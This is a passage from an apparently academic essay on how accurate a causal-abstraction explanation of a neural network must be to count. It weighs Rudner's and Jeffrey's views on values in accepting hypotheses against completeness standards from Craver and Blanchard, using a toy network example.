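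Rudner was writing about the probability that a hypothesis is true, which IIA does not measure. An IIA of 93.75% doesn't mean there is a 93.75% chance that U computes A∧B, and we know U doesn't compute it. His argument applies to two choices in a certificate such as "at least 90% accurate, with 95% confidence": the confidence level, which reflects how bad it would be to overestimate the score, and the required accuracy, which reflects how bad the mismatches themselves would be.

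The second choice is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose an engineer often needs to know what the constructed network would output after a swap. Asking the algorithm saves c each time, compared with running the network, and each mismatch costs L. If the algorithm's accuracy is a, the engineer's average gain per use is:

c − (1 − a)L

This is zero or more when:

a ≥ 1 − c/L

With c = 1, the threshold is 95% when L = 20 and 99.9% when L = 1,000. The simple algorithm's accuracy is 93.75%, so it is worth using as long as the loss from a mismatch (L) is at most 16 times the saving from each use (c).

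The engineer could also use the simple algorithm but run the network whenever the source is 1, 1, 1, which avoids all four failures and gives up an eighth of the savings. Another option is to add ¬C to the rule for P. The table shows the average gain per use with c = 1, before subtracting any extra work needed to find or apply the longer rule.

| What the engineer uses | L = 1 | L = 8 | L = 20 | L = 1,000 |
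| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P = A∧B for every swap | 0.94 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −61.50 |
| P = A∧B, but the network when the source is 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| P = A∧B∧¬C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

We can now use Kinney's measure to value the missing detail. Adding ¬C is worth about 0.06 per use if L is 1, and 0.125 if L is 2 or more. The value stops rising there because, however harmful a mismatch becomes, the engineer can always run the network for the one source that causes trouble. An explanation that fails in a known place can therefore be safe to use even if its score is far below the threshold. The formula assumes that we must either trust the algorithm everywhere or not use it at all.

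It also assumes that the swaps in the test resemble the swaps in use. The 93.75% accuracy gives all 64 pairs equal weight. If the engineer asks only about swaps that should change the output, the accuracy is 75%, and the algorithm is worth using only if the loss from a mismatch is at most four times the saving. If someone else chooses the swaps and wants the engineer to lose, they will choose only swaps that fail. Statisticians' minimax rule for such situations is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, calls it a counsel of extreme pessimism. It is the right rule against an opponent, and it would lead the engineer to judge the algorithm by its largest mismatch instead of its average mismatch.

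High thresholds also take more swaps to check. Suppose we test only a sample of swaps, with its size fixed in advance, and none fail. To conclude with 95% confidence that the accuracy is at least 95%, we need 59 swaps. To conclude with the same confidence that it is at least 99.9%, we need 2,995. If even one swap failed, we would need a larger sample in either case.

The formula treats c and L as known amounts that belong to the same person, which they often aren't. A company may save money by relying on an algorithm instead of checking its network, while the loss from a mismatch falls on someone whose loan application the network rejects. Rudner called the judgement involved an ethical one, and it remains so when expressed in numbers.

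### One hypothesis, many uses

Jeffrey agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis requires judging how serious a mistake would be, but he concluded that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. He argued that they should instead work out how probable each one is and leave the decisions to the people who have to act.

His main reason was that a single hypothesis has many uses. Suppose that tests on a batch of polio vaccine make it highly probable that the batch contains no live virus. That probability might be high enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify which the vaccine is for. A general scientific law is relevant to so many decisions that it makes no sense to ask how serious it would be to accept it by mistake.

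Published explanations of neural networks are in much the same position as Jeffrey's laws. An engineer with a single use and a known L can calculate a threshold, but researchers who publish an algorithm don't know whether readers will use it to satisfy curiosity or to certify a medical device, so no single threshold can be right for all of them.

### Does a graded score end the dispute?

There is a good argument that grading explanations by accuracy ends the dispute between minimality and completeness. If accuracy comes in degrees, the two sides agree about what an explanation is and differ in how much accuracy they need. Those who favor minimality accept less accuracy in return for a simpler explanation, while those who favor completeness want more.

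Millière and Buckner lend this some support, holding that an approximate abstraction can reflect a network's causal structure faithfully enough for "genuine explanation", but they don't say how faithful it must be. Jacovi and Goldberg made a fuller case in 2020, when researchers often tested explanations by looking for a single counterexample. They complained that such tests would always find one. They called for a standard for when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful, and suggested grading faithfulness either by model and task or by region of the input space. If we graded it by region, we could trust an explanation for some inputs even if it fails for others.

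They argue too quickly that an explanation must depart from the model's actual reasoning on some inputs because it always loses information about the model. The pair-comparing algorithm loses a great deal of information about the toy network and still passes every permitted test. Whether a simple explanation of a large network must make mistakes is an empirical question. The evidence so far suggests that it usually does, which is enough to support their practical point.

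The argument works well when both sides have the same decision to make. Suppose that finding and applying the longer rule, the one with ¬C, takes effort worth 0.1 per use to the engineer. If L is 20, the longer rule gains 0.9, which beats both alternatives in the table, so even someone who likes minimal explanations should include ¬C. If L is 1, the simple rule gains 0.94, and someone who likes complete explanations should leave ¬C out, at least for this job. Once both sides agree on L, the effort and the mix of swaps, their disagreement is resolved.

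However, people usually want to know whether the network implements an algorithm, not just whether to rely on it, and that sounds like a yes-or-no question. The answer is clearly yes only at 100%, and even then only if the maps are restricted, since unrestricted maps let any algorithm for the task reach 100%. Saying yes at a lower score requires a cut-off, which the scale doesn't provide. On this view, grading only changes the dispute, so that two people who used to argue about whether to include ¬C now argue about whether 93.75% counts as implementing A∧B.

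A cut-off is hard to defend because the same score can have very different causes. Take the 70% that worried Pîslar and her co-authors, and suppose that the answers are "yes" and "no". An algorithm could score 70% because it is right about most sources but fails on a rare combination of features that the test happens to include often. It could also score 70% by being right for 40% of the sources and no better than a coin toss for the rest. Even a variable paired with a unit that has no effect would score 70% if 70% of the swaps shouldn't change the answer. Saying that the network implements the algorithm "70%" doesn't help in any of these cases.

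There are three replies to the charge that grading only moves the dispute.

One option is to report the share of inputs that an explanation covers at a range of required accuracies, instead of at just one. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* plots this share at four accuracies. Readers can then apply whichever threshold they like. This is close to Jeffrey's position, and it is good practice. But one explanation may cover more inputs at some accuracies and less at others. In that study, combinations of algorithms beat single ones only at the stricter accuracies. Anyone choosing between explanations must still decide which accuracies matter.

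Rudner answered this reply by arguing that a scientist who reports the strength of the evidence has already accepted a hypothesis, namely that the evidence has that strength, so the report still involves a value judgement. His argument has some force when the curve comes from a sample, because someone has to choose a confidence level, but very little when we have simply counted 60 successes in 64 swaps. Even with a sample, a poorly chosen confidence level usually does less harm than a poorly chosen threshold, since readers can see the number of tests and recalculate.

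Another option is to make the claim itself graded. We can truthfully say "the algorithm and the network agree on 93.75% of these swaps" without choosing a cut-off, but we can conclude less from it. If the network really stored A∧B in U, we could infer that U is 1 on the input 1, 1, 1. We can't infer this from the graded claim, and U is not in fact 1 on that input. We can only estimate how often we would be right about a swap drawn at random from the same 64. A score of 75% also doesn't mean that a network partly implements an algorithm. Networks trained to use And-Or-And scored about that much for And-Or, which they had not been trained to use.

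The last reply is to tie the cut-off to a use, as the engineer did. This gives a reason for the number, but it supports only the conclusion that the algorithm is good enough for that use. Two engineers for whom errors do different amounts of harm can reach opposite verdicts about the same algorithm and network without either being mistaken, but they can't both be right if they disagree about whether the network implements the algorithm. A cut-off chosen this way therefore helps people decide whether to rely on the algorithm, but those who wanted to know what the network computes will feel, with some justification, that their question hasn't been answered.

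### Relevance as a fact about the mechanism

Those who want complete explanations can add that nothing about the constructed network depends on c or L. On the input 1, 1, 0, the network outputs 1. If we make the connection from C to U carry a 1 instead of a 0, and leave C's other connection alone, U switches off and the output becomes 0. The connection can therefore change the output, whether or not anyone ever uses the network for anything.

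By Craver and Kaplan's standard, an explanation is incomplete if it omits any relevant part, however hard that part would be to add. Someone has to choose the contrast to explain, and the choice reflects an interest. But once we ask why the output is 1 rather than 0, the network's structure determines which parts are relevant. On this view, the engineer who leaves out ¬C has an incomplete explanation, even though she has a good reason not to improve it. Craver allows for such practical reasons, and Kinney says that he leaves plenty of room for research without a practical motive, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

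Some philosophers think that even the right amount of abstraction doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. Franklin-Hall, who doubts that anyone has found such a standard, calls it a "holy grail", and Kinney thinks it isn't worth looking for. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, thinks we already have it. His case involves a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. It pecks at a scarlet object, and we can explain this in three ways:

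- It pecked because the object was scarlet.
- It pecked because the object was red.
- It pecked because the object was red, or someone tickled it, or someone offered it food.

The second explanation seems best because, as Blanchard argues, an explanation should identify the changes that would have made the outcome different. This judgement doesn't depend on what we want from the pigeon. The first explanation wrongly implies that the pigeon wouldn't have pecked at a crimson object. If we read it as comparing scarlet only with, say, cyan, it is accurate but leaves out all the other colours. The third covers more ways to make a pigeon peck, but doesn't identify the colour as the thing to change on this occasion.

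We can extend Blanchard's standard to the constructed network. The explanation with no internal variable stayed on the frontier because it was the shortest, but it doesn't identify any internal change that would alter the output. That is a flaw by Blanchard's standard, whatever the costs. The standard also seems to favour the rule with ¬C over the simple one, because the longer rule correctly describes what would happen to U if C changed. But Blanchard defends the standard only for explanations of single events. He suggests that when we explain a general pattern, such as why pigeons peck, a list of every possible cause may be appropriate. An algorithm describes what a network does on many inputs, so it looks more like an explanation of a pattern, and his argument may not apply to it.

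A bigger difficulty is that large networks have too many relevant parts. The constructed network is small enough for an explanation to include everything that makes a difference. But in a language model, a small change to almost any weight will slightly alter the probability of the next word, and a large enough change to many of them could change the model's answer. If all of these weights are relevant, a complete explanation is hardly shorter than the network. A defender of completeness can avoid this by counting only changes within the network's ordinary range, or only effects above a certain size, but either limit brings back a threshold.

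How much each part of a network affects the outcome, under a stated set of interventions, is as much a fact about the network as whether the part has any effect, and it doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. If leaving one part out of the explanation causes four mismatches and leaving out another causes forty, the first is the smaller omission on that test, even for people who would accept neither.
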